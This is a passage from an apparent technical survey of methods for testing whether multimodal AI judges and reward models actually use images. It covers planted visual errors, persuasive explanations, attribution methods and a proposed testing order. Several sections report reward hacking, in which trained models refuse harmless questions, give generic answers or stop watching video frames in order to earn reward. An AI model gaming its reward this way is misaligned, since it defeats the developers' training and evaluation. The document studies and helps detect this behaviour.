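An auditor can also keep the image fixed and edit the text by putting one visual error into a good answer, attaching a convincing explanation to a wrong one, or adding a passage that contradicts the picture. In most of these tests, the auditor knows how the judge should respond. For example, if a photograph shows a red fence and the auditor changes "red fence" to "blue fence" in the answer, the score should fall. An attribution can measure how much the word "blue" changed the score, but not whether the score should have changed. Judges often fail these tests, even on visual details they can report correctly when asked directly.

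### Failing to see, or seeing and following the answer

A judge that prefers the blue-fence caption may have misread the photograph, or it may have read it correctly and still followed the caption. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* separates these cases with an extra question. The researchers changed a visual detail in correct answers and left the reasoning intact. When a judge scored the altered answer at least as high as the correct one, they counted an error and asked the same model about the detail directly. They classed the error as a failure to see if the model replied wrongly, and as following the altered answer if it replied correctly.

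| Judge | Correct (%) | Failed to see (%) | Saw, but followed the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 85.7 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

The percentages are shares of all comparisons. Flex-Judge is an existing model trained for judging, and Perception-Judge is the version the researchers trained further. For all three models, more than half of the errors involved details the model could report. This fits the studies of hidden states, which found that models often encode a visual detail without using it.

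Lucky guesses probably inflate the last column. Suppose a judge sees 40% of the details and always acts on them, and guesses on the rest. It would be wrong in 30% of comparisons. If every direct question had two possible replies, the judge would guess the correct reply in half of those errors, giving 15% in each column. Qwen2.5-VL's results are similar. Questions about colors and counts have more than two possible replies, so luck can't explain the whole column, but the true share of comparisons where the judge saw the detail and didn't act on it is probably lower than the column shows. The column also includes ties, where the judge didn't prefer the wrong answer.

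The untrained judges recognized the correct answer more than 80% of the time when the altered answer contained bad reasoning as well as a wrong visual detail. Their accuracy fell by over 10 points when only the visual detail was wrong. A test that mixes the two kinds of error will therefore overstate how well a judge checks the image.

To train Perception-Judge, the researchers used about 3,000 examples, each with a correct answer, a copy of it with a visual error, and a copy with both visual and reasoning errors. The judge had to rank all three, and its reward fell in steps from 1 for the right order to 0 for the reverse. Training nearly halved the errors in which Flex-Judge detected the relevant detail in the image but still relied on the answer's text.

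Agreement with human preferences improved much less, from 62.3% to 64.5% of pairs without ties. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training samples, it reached 64.1% with ordinary preference pairs and 64.8% with rankings that included planted errors, so planted errors added little on ordinary pairs. The test errors were also the same kind as the training errors, so the judge may partly have learned how such edits are worded, as reward models did with the hallucinations in POVID.

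### Forty kinds of planted error

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on more than 4,000 altered answers and images, covering 40 kinds of error. For questions about images, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a good answer to each of 600 prompts and then plant errors in it, such as calling a dalmatian a labrador. Human reviewers kept the errors that should lower a score and put harmless edits, such as paraphrases, in a separate group.

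The table covers answers about images, judged with the simplest prompts. For judges that scored one answer at a time, it shows how often the score stayed the same after an edit. A judge that compared the original and edited answers directly missed an error if it didn't choose only the original. A judge that had the original as a reference missed an error if it gave the flawed answer a perfect score.

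| Judge | Score unchanged, planted error (%) | Score unchanged, harmless edit (%) | Missed in comparison (%) | Missed with reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3 | 43.4 | 13.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1 | 47.8 | 15.7 | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 | 43.1 | 22.8 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 50.0 | 14.3 | 21.8 |

Khan and colleagues recommend direct comparison because it missed the fewest errors. The scores look worse when the harmless edits are considered along with the miss rates. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its score for 58% of planted errors and 57% of harmless edits, so a changed score was hardly evidence that it had found an error. The measure also counts a change in either direction, so a judge that raised its score for the flawed answer would get credit for noticing the error.

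Direct comparison has a similar problem. Only 14.6% of harmless edits left Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict unaffected. Khan and colleagues suggest that judges tend to pick a winner even when both answers are equally good. But if they scored harmless edits by the same rule as planted errors, Gemini chose the original over 85% of harmless edits and 87% of planted errors. In that case, it may have preferred the original wording without checking the image. Running the comparisons without images would test this, as it did for GEDR. Gemini also wrote both the answers and the errors, which may have helped it as a judge.

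Judges sometimes mentioned an error in their written justification but still didn't lower the score. A larger reasoning budget didn't reliably help, and it generally made direct comparisons worse.

Even a set of 40 kinds of error covers only those the designers thought of. A judge can catch some of these without the image, such as a sentence that calls a bridge both open and closed. The kinds they missed matter most when the judge supplies rewards for training, because training can then favor those errors.

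### Explanations that support a wrong answer

An auditor can also keep the answer fixed and add an explanation. Cai and colleagues did this with 180 answers written by GPT-5.4 mini, 96 of them wrong, and asked 14 judges to accept or reject each one. Each explanation was a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning that came with the answer, or an argument using one of 41 persuasion techniques.

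| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |

A plain justification was about as effective as deliberate persuasion at getting judges to accept wrong answers. When wrong answers came without an explanation, judges called some of them "definitely incorrect", but they accepted 36% to 39% of those once a plausible explanation was included.

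Judges rejected fewer correct answers too, so average accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong (d′) from its general willingness to accept answers (c):

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

c = ½ [ z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected) ]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, with 50% at 0. A lower c means the judge accepts more readily. Using the average rates in the table, we find that a plain justification lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.61. When Cai and colleagues calculated the values for each judge separately, c fell by an average of 0.39 and the change in d′ was indistinguishable from zero.

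The harm depends on how a developer uses the judge. If two competing answers both have explanations, the judge's added leniency should raise both scores and leave the difference between them largely unchanged. The leniency can still affect the outcome if only one answer has an explanation, or if the developer filters answers with a fixed cutoff. In reinforcement learning, a model could earn more reward by explaining its answers, even when they are wrong.

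The judges responded to what the explanations said. Generic text made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. The judges could answer only 52% of these questions themselves, and following a relevant explanation can be reasonable when a question is hard. But Cai and colleagues also tested 70 easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, and persuasive arguments still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to about 77%.

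Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions on the main set, rejecting more wrong answers with an explanation than without one. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with one.

When Cai and colleagues replaced the real images with blank ones, d′ fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and explanation condition. The judges were therefore still using the image to tell right answers from wrong ones. The explanations mainly changed how readily the judges accepted any answer, right or wrong.

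Visual emphasis can also mislead judges. On a set of everyday scenes, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 57.5% of those that came with a plain text explanation. When a red box also marked the object named in the wrong answer, the rate fell to 50.3%, although the box added no evidence for that answer.

The best remedies were telling the judge to be conservative and having it answer the question before judging. Both helped on average, but the results varied by model. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1 point.

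### Text that contradicts the image

Suppose a photograph shows a blue sky, and a passage beside it calls the sky gray. The model's preference between the two sources can be measured as log-odds:

preference = ln( probability of the text's answer / probability of the image's answer )

If the model gives "gray" a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.2, the preference is ln 3, or 1.1. A positive number means the model favors the text's answer, a negative number means it favors the image's, and 0 means it favors neither. Barua and colleagues average the log-probability over each answer's tokens so that longer answers aren't at a disadvantage. Log-odds are more informative than a count of which answer the model prefers, because they also show changes too small to reverse the choice. In a scalar reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the difference between the two answers' scores is already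 a log-odds, so an auditor could add a false passage to the question and record how much the difference changes.

A model's preference for image or text can change with the type of image. Qwen3.5-4B favored the text on real-world scenes, where the text's total influence was 1.94 times the image's, but favored the image on scanned documents, where the ratio was 0.95. It gave text evidence about the same weight in both cases, but the passages for documents supplied only 1.44 times as much evidence as the images, which reduced the text's total influence. Even mild blur made the model favor the text on documents, probably because blur makes small print illegible.

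*Grounding on Request* (Dassen, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation in three small models given pictures with contradictory captions. Qwen3.5-4B followed the image in 16% of cases on COCO-CF, which changes what is named in ordinary photographs and captions, and in 70% on Ground-CF, which varies color, shape, number and position. Gemma-3-4B followed it in 32% and 43%, respectively. An auditor who tested a model on only one of these datasets could draw the wrong conclusion about its behavior on the other.

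Unless a model is told which source to follow, neither source is the correct one, so these results measure preference rather than error. Dassen and colleagues therefore also told the models which source to follow, then edited that source. When told to follow the image on COCO-CF, Gemma-3-4B answered 33.6% of questions correctly before the edit, but only 15.0% correctly both before and after it. In nine of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, at least a quarter of the initially correct answers failed to follow an edited image. This never happened with edited text. Some of the correct answers had evidently come from something other than the image.

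Both studies tested models that answer questions. A judge should normally follow the image when an answer contradicts it, so a strong preference for text on such tests would be a warning sign. But the preference would have to be measured again while the model is judging.

### Wrong questions and wrong images

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, replaced whole inputs instead of single details. They built 1,804 test samples and had 26 models score answers from 1 to 10 before and after nine kinds of change. For changes that should lower a score, they measure Bias-Deviation, and for harmless changes they measure Bias-Conformity. With y as the original score and ŷ as the new one:

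Bias-Deviation = mean of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

Bias-Conformity = mean of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

A fall from 9 to 5 gives a Bias-Deviation of 4/8, or 0.5. A perfect judge would score close to 1 on both measures. The table gives the Bias-Deviation of selected judges and the average over all of them.

| Judge | Black image | Image from another sample | Question from another sample |
|---|---|---|---|
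| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 0.177 | 0.529 | 0.991 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.989 |
| Average | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.976 |

Almost every judge gave a very low score to an answer that didn't fit the question, but many gave a high score to an answer that didn't fit the image. One of these was LLaVA-Critic, which was trained for judging, so such training doesn't necessarily fix the problem. When both the image and the question were removed, GPT-5.1's scores fell by only 20% of the maximum possible drop, so the answer's wording alone was enough for most of the score. Strong models varied widely, and Gemini 3 Pro handled mismatched images almost perfectly.

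Small Bias-Deviation values may be noise, because the metric counts random decreases in score but not random increases. Edits that changed an image's appearance but not its content moved GPT-5 mini's scores by an average of 12% of the possible range, and a black image lowered them by 11%. Subtracting the decreases caused by harmless edits would correct for this, much as the Verdict Grounding Score does.

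The right score for an answer is also debatable when the image is missing. Lee and colleagues let three judges decline to score, and the judges declined in 6.5% to 26% of cases, but the overall results changed little. Using a mismatched image instead avoids most of this problem, because the judge can see that the answer describes something else.

### Reacting to an image that should not count

A judge can also respond to an image when it shouldn't. Omar and colleagues added a picture and told judges in the prompt to ignore it, but about a fifth of the labels still changed. Better judges changed fewer labels. The rate was about 15% for the seven of 13 judges that passed, in at least one setup, a test of whether they could replace a human annotator. For the other six, it was about 26% when the picture matched the sentence.

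Omar and colleagues conclude that the presence of a picture matters, not what it shows, but their data suggest that its content has some effect, in the wrong direction. When two pictures with opposite meanings led to different labels, the seven better judges each followed the meaning shown in only 12% to 39% of cases, well below the 50% expected by chance. However, most of these judges' changes were small, and 71% did not cross the line between figurative and literal.

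*MM-JudgeBias* found a smaller effect in a similar test. Adding an unrelated image to a text-only question moved scores by an average of 9.5% of the possible range.

When an attribution method attributes a large share of a verdict to the image, the judge could therefore be easily distracted rather than well grounded. An auditor can tell the difference by testing both images that should change the verdict and images that shouldn't.

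### Making the judge check each claim

MJ1, the judge built by Kumar and colleagues, checks each claim in the answers against its own description of the images, which is meant to stop it from accepting an answer's account unchecked. Using MJ1's prompt on the untrained base model raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. Each test had 500 pairs, so the gain on reasoning is fewer than ten pairs and could be chance.

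Most of MJ1's improvement came with training. On the full reasoning task, it scored 76.4%, and its base model scored 57.3%. Training rewarded the correct choice, the required format, and consistency when the two answers swapped places. Before Kumar and colleagues added the consistency reward, the judge chose the first answer about twice as often as the second.

Consistency under swapping doesn't prove that a judge uses the image, since a judge that always prefers the shorter answer would also be consistent. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write consistent reasoning that has nothing to do with the image. They have some evidence against this, because the untrained model was most consistent when shown the real images and least consistent when shown images from other samples, which suggests that conflict between the image and the claims disrupts its reasoning.

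Planting errors in the answers that MJ1 reads would be a more direct test. The checking step should mark the false claim as inconsistent with the image, and the score should then fall. Both the check and the score need testing, because the judges in *Seeing Isn't Believing* sometimes wrote that an answer contained an error but left its score unchanged.

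## Whether these measurements can screen a reward model before deployment

A developer with a finished reward model can accept it, reject it or retrain it. Accepting one that relies on a text-only shortcut passes the fault into every model trained against its scores, while rejecting one that uses the image well wastes a usable model. Rejection is the cheaper choice when:

P(shortcut-reliant, given the test results) > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

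If accepting a reward model that relies on shortcuts does nine times as much harm as discarding a usable one, a 10% probability that the model relies on shortcuts is enough to reject it. No existing test gives that probability for a multimodal reward model. Attributions can identify unusual decisions, and behavioral tests can show that a model uses the image for particular facts. Nobody appears to have shown that either method predicts how a model trained against the reward will behave.

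### Searching for an unknown shortcut

An auditor usually doesn't know what shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help then. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as relying on the shortcut if adding the planted feature moved more than 85% of other images into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

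For images that contain the hospital tag, the table gives the similarity between each method's attribution map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and above 0.75 as high.

| Attribution method | Hand X-rays, shortcut-reliant | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, shortcut-reliant | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
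| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The attribution maps highlight the tag when a classifier relies on it. But on the dog photographs, they highlight it almost as strongly when the classifier ignores it, and the plain gradient highlights it more strongly in that case. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would often wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on it. *Feature salience* (2026) suggests that this happens because attributions follow how much a feature stands out, not how useful it is for the task.

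Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of shortcut-reliant and normal classifiers on images without the tag, which is all an auditor has if the shortcut is unknown. They conclude that these maps would not alert anyone to the shortcut. This evidence is weaker, because on hand X-rays the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, so the maps did differ. To know whether the shortcut caused the difference, one would also need the similarity between two normal classifiers trained from different random seeds.

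Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. When people saw no explanation of the classifier's predictions, their median rating for one that relied on a shortcut was 4. Attribution maps, influential training examples and a concept-based method called TCAV each lowered it to 3, which is not a rejection. When people were also warned about possible shortcuts, only TCAV lowered the rating to 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, so it works only if someone has already thought of the shortcut.

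Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even when people don't notice it. They replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted feature, they trained 100 shortcut-reliant and 100 clean models on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The table gives the range of its accuracy over three planted features, where guessing would give 50%.

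| Explanation | dSprites (%) | 3dshapes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 72–83 | 99–100 |
| Influential training examples | 80–89 | 68–87 |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74 | 57–72 |

On 3dshapes, attribution maps gave at least 98% accuracy even for images from unrelated classes without the planted feature, where a person would see nothing odd. Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the earlier similarity scores are hard to interpret, because pure noise maps scored 0.996 in comparisons of shortcut-reliant and clean models, while ideal maps scored 0.991.

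The reply doesn't solve the auditor's problem, because each classifier was trained on models with the same planted feature as the models it was tested on. To copy the method, an auditor would need dozens of reward models with a known shortcut, and the resulting classifier would detect only that shortcut. But the classifier judged each model from a single explanation, and an auditor can collect thousands from one reward model. Combining them should raise accuracy, provided the classifier's errors differ from image to image.

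Two newer studies compare whole models in this way. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained image classifiers at four levels of shortcut and checked whether attributions to real objects shrank as accuracy on clean images fell. With its own attribution method, the two correlated at 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on the other, while competing methods gave inconsistent results. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divided images into blocks, ranked them by importance, and tested whether the rankings differed between three models over a whole dataset. Neither study included text or a reward model.

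### Flagging decisions and flagging models

Hasić and colleagues' detector looks for unusual attributions. It caught most decisions that followed a planted shortcut, but those shortcuts were rare in the training data (2% or 6%). *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that such detectors rely on a model behaving differently on inputs with a shortcut, and that a person still has to decide whether an unusual group of decisions is a fault.

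The assumption fails when a shortcut is common. The digit detector compares each decision with its 25th-nearest neighbor among 200 others. Only four of those used each shortcut, so the 25th neighbor could not have used the same one. If at least 25 of the 200 (12.5%) used a shortcut, all 25 nearest neighbors of a new shortcut decision could have used it too, and the new decision would look normal. If a reward model trained on POVID decided most pairs from the wording, the detector would flag the few decisions in which the model used the image, because those would be the unusual ones.

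Counting flags doesn't help either, because a 10% threshold flags about 10% of typical inputs whether the model is sound or not.

Some shortcuts aren't visible in the input being examined. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to training photographs, and the resulting model often mistook sheep for cows in test photographs that had no patch. Attribution on a test photograph can't highlight a patch that isn't in it, so the paper traces the decision back to features of the training images, which requires the training data.

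False alarms are also a problem when shortcuts are rare. Suppose 50 of a reward model's 1,000 decisions follow a shortcut, and the detector catches 74% of them, as it did for the planted text line at the 10% threshold. It would then flag 37 of the 50. Hasić and colleagues saw no false alarms at that threshold on 15 ordinary digits, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 18% would also raise none on 15 digits about one time in 20. At that rate, it would flag 171 of the 950 ordinary decisions, and only 37 of its 208 flags (18%) would be correct.

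The share of correct flags rises to 39% if the false-alarm rate is 6%, and to 80% if it is 1%. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 ordinary inputs without a false alarm. Even if only 18% of flags are correct, a flagged decision is more than three times as likely as a random one to involve a shortcut, so flags are useful for choosing which decisions a person should review, but they are not grounds for rejecting a model.

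### The methods side by side

No published study appears to have directly compared attributions with behavioral tests on multimodal reward models. The closest studies are Hasić and colleagues' tests on classifiers, Nadaf's comparison of attribution with patching in text-only reward models, and Khanbayov and Kurban's comparison of behavioral tests on judges.

The table therefore combines evidence from different models and tasks, and the last column is partly inference. A miss is a shortcut-reliant model that passes, and a false alarm is a usable model that fails.

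| Method | Access needed | Cost per pair | What it detects | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the image | Outputs | One extra margin | Accuracy lost without the image | False alarm, because changed choices cancel out |
| Text-only copy with Shortcut-Failure Degradation | Training data and a second training run | One extra margin, after training | Failures shared with a model that has no image | False alarm, because mislabeled pairs count as shared failures |
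| InterSHAP or Shapley-Taylor with two modalities | Outputs | Four margins | Size of the image's effect on the margin | Miss, because irrelevant effects count as image use |
| MM-SHAP | Outputs | About 81 margins for 40 words and patches | Credit for each word and patch | False alarm, because it leaned toward text |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | Scores for each verdict | 45–71 seconds on one GPU | Unusual decisions and the content behind them | Miss, because common shortcuts look normal |
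| Layer attribution and patching | Weights | 10 seconds, or 30 minutes with patching | Where the margin forms | Either, because a large contribution may not be a cause |
| Verdict Grounding Score | Outputs and edited images | Three verdicts and a checked edit | Whether a verdict follows a visible fact | False alarm, from missed edits or a scoring threshold |
| Grounded-error detection rate | Outputs and planted errors | One margin | Preference for the visually correct answer | Miss if the wording reveals the error, false alarm if there are many ties |

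The two measurements tend to err in opposite directions, so an auditor can trust different results from each. The Verdict Grounding Score tends to raise false alarms, so a high score is convincing evidence that the reward model is sound, but a low score may not indicate a fault. Two-modality attribution tends to miss faults, so a large image effect doesn't show that the model is sound. But if the image has almost no effect on the margin in pairs that only the image can decide, the model has a problem.

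### Training against a reward that can't check the image

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the damage that weak rewards do. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The main experiments used fixed rules as rewards, not trained reward models:

- **Outcome-only:** the rule knows whether the question is risky and checks the response for phrases of refusal.
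- **Answer-aware:** the rule also rewards words that appear in a reference answer.
- **Evidence-aware:** the rule also rewards naming things from a list of the image's contents, and penalizes words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged whether each response showed reward hacking, such as refusing a harmless question or giving a generic answer. The table gives the percentage of responses it judged to be reward hacking on 320 questions with clear labels.

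| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but they still did it. On 54.9% of questions, even the largest model gave a worse response after training with the outcome-only rule than before. When Yao and colleagues included questions with ambiguous risk, the smallest model's hacking rate under that rule rose from 42.6% to 48.1%.

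These results suggest caution about screening reward models by image use alone. The outcome-only and answer-aware rules never receive the image, so any measure of image use would score both at zero, yet their hacking rates differ by 17 points for the smallest model. The evidence-aware rule depends on what the image contains, and it led to more hacking than the answer-aware rule at every model size. Each of those gaps is only 7 to 11 responses out of 320, so the agreement across sizes is only suggestive. A model can earn the evidence reward by naming objects without using them to answer the question.

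On chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the list with a judge that checked the response against the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps when the verifier is reliable. But the comparison changes the task as well as the verifier. Qwen3-VL-235B also both supplied the reward and graded the results, so the results would not reveal errors that it consistently misses.

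### When a video model stops watching

A model can learn to neglect visual evidence even when its reward checks answers correctly. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos, with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. At intervals during training, Xu shuffled the video frames for a separate set of 640 questions about the order of events and measured how often the model's answer stayed the same. A model that follows the order of events should often change its answer.

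The share of unchanged answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 until about step 16, then rose to about 0.91 over about a dozen steps. In a second run with a different seed, the share rose at the same point. Guessing among five options would give 0.2, so the shortcut was partly present from the start, and training strengthened it quickly.

Xu then subtracted a penalty whenever a correct answer survived the shuffling.

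| Penalty | Answers unchanged after shuffling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Xu interprets the lost accuracy as inflation from the shortcut, but the penalty itself could also explain some of the loss. With a penalty of 1, a correct answer that stays the same after shuffling earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, so the reward favors the wrong answer. Some questions may also be answerable from a single frame, and a model that used the video properly would be right to give the same answer after shuffling.

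The timing of the penalty seemed to matter. When Xu applied a penalty of 1 for fifty steps before the rise, the unchanged share fell to 0.60, but it ended between 0.78 and 0.88 when he applied the same penalty well after the rise. Part of this gap arises because the share started higher in the late case. All the runs used one model and one kind of penalty, so the exact steps may not carry over to other models.

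Benchmark scores would not reveal the problem. *Same Reward, Different Skills* trained models on geometry questions with gray rectangles in place of the diagrams, then tested them with the real diagrams. They improved 52% as much as normal at 3 billion parameters and 78% as much at 7 billion. In two longer runs with real diagrams, benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while accuracy at locating named points in plots fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

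### Has any early score predicted the outcome?

No published measure of image reliance in multimodal reward models appears to have predicted the result of training. Yao and colleagues propose the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate, which is the share of hacking among responses that receive a higher reward than the starting model's. It requires responses from the trained model, so it can monitor training but can't screen a reward beforehand. Khanbayov and Kurban found no reliable link between either of their scores and how often judges selected wrong answers.

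The closest success came from testing the training questions. Before training, *Same Reward, Different Skills* sampled 16 answers to each question with the image and 16 without. On its specially built plots, the model was right without the image only 0.3% of the time. Training then raised accuracy at finding an unnamed point from 42.5% to 87.5%, while training on gray images gave almost no gain. Adding captions that answered the questions cut the gain by nearly two thirds, as expected if the model learns to use the image only when it is needed.

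A similar check should be possible for a reward model, although nobody seems to have tried it. The developer would have the starting model answer each question with and without the image, then count how often the reward model scores the answer written without the image at least as high as the other. If this happens often, training can raise the reward without improving how the model uses images.

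Studies of text and code also consider the starting model. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines both how often a text judge accepts a type of bad answer and how often the starting model produces it. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tests whether a quantity measured at the start of code training predicts later hacking. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does, so the same serious flaw in a reward model may badly damage one model without affecting another.

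Predictive scores need careful validation. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked whether coding tasks that its audit flagged as exploitable showed the expected pattern across several models. Unverified flags passed this check about as well as random ones, so correlation with other models' results was not enough to validate the audit.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy doesn't always predict how well it will work in use. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predicted best-of-N performance for text reward models, but results in reinforcement learning also depended on whether the reward model and the model being trained came from the same family. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several findings that more accurate reward models don't necessarily produce better language models.

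Li and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, retrained a reward head on mistakes made by the model it would grade. Selecting image captions with the new head reduced hallucination by 5.1 points on CHAIR, a measure of objects that a caption mentions but the image lacks. The new head scored lower on every reward benchmark, so a developer who screened by benchmark would have rejected it. A very low score was still a useful warning. Another head, which scored 36% on the first Multimodal RewardBench, below chance, chose the more hallucinated captions in every best-of-N test.

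Training also changes the answers that a reward model has to grade. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that strong optimization pushes a model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable. A reward model that passes every test on ordinary answers can therefore still fail on the answers that training produces.

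### An order of testing

The following order of tests is inferred from the evidence, and nobody has tested it as a procedure. It starts with tests that can establish image use and need few resources, and leaves those that need more for models that pass.

1. **Plant one visual error in each of at least 100 good answers.** Check how often the reward model scores the original higher, then repeat without the images. If there are no ties, 59 correct choices out of 100 are enough to rule out guessing at the 5% level. Without the images, the result should stay near half.
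2. **Test pairs in which the wording favors the worse answer.** With the training data, a developer can train a text-only copy and use the unfamiliar pairs it gets wrong. An outside auditor can use suspected cues such as length. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers by taking cases where a cue points to the wrong label and checking whether the classifier follows it more often than when the cue is absent. This test can catch a common shortcut, because it doesn't require shortcut decisions to be unusual.
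3. **Edit some images so that the better answer changes.** Check whether the margin changes sign, and include harmless edits as a control. If the margin doesn't follow the edit, check that the edit is valid and visible before blaming the reward model.
4. **Use attributions to investigate the failures.** Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is safer than interpreting one model's shares.
5. **Try the reward model on the model it will train.** Begin with best-of-N selection, then do a short training run and measure image use every few steps. In Xu's experiment, a check at step 50 would have come after the shortcut had formed.

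The second step needs its own data because ordinary test sets can hide a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation and test data often contain the same misleading patterns as the training data. The reward model trained on POVID looked perfect for this reason.

A reward model that fails the first step shouldn't grade visual facts, whether it is blind to the image, misreads it or often gives tied scores. One that passes the first step but fails the second can use the image but often doesn't, so it is a good candidate for retraining. Reweighting the training pairs may be enough, but data like POVID, where the shortcut almost always works, would have to be replaced.
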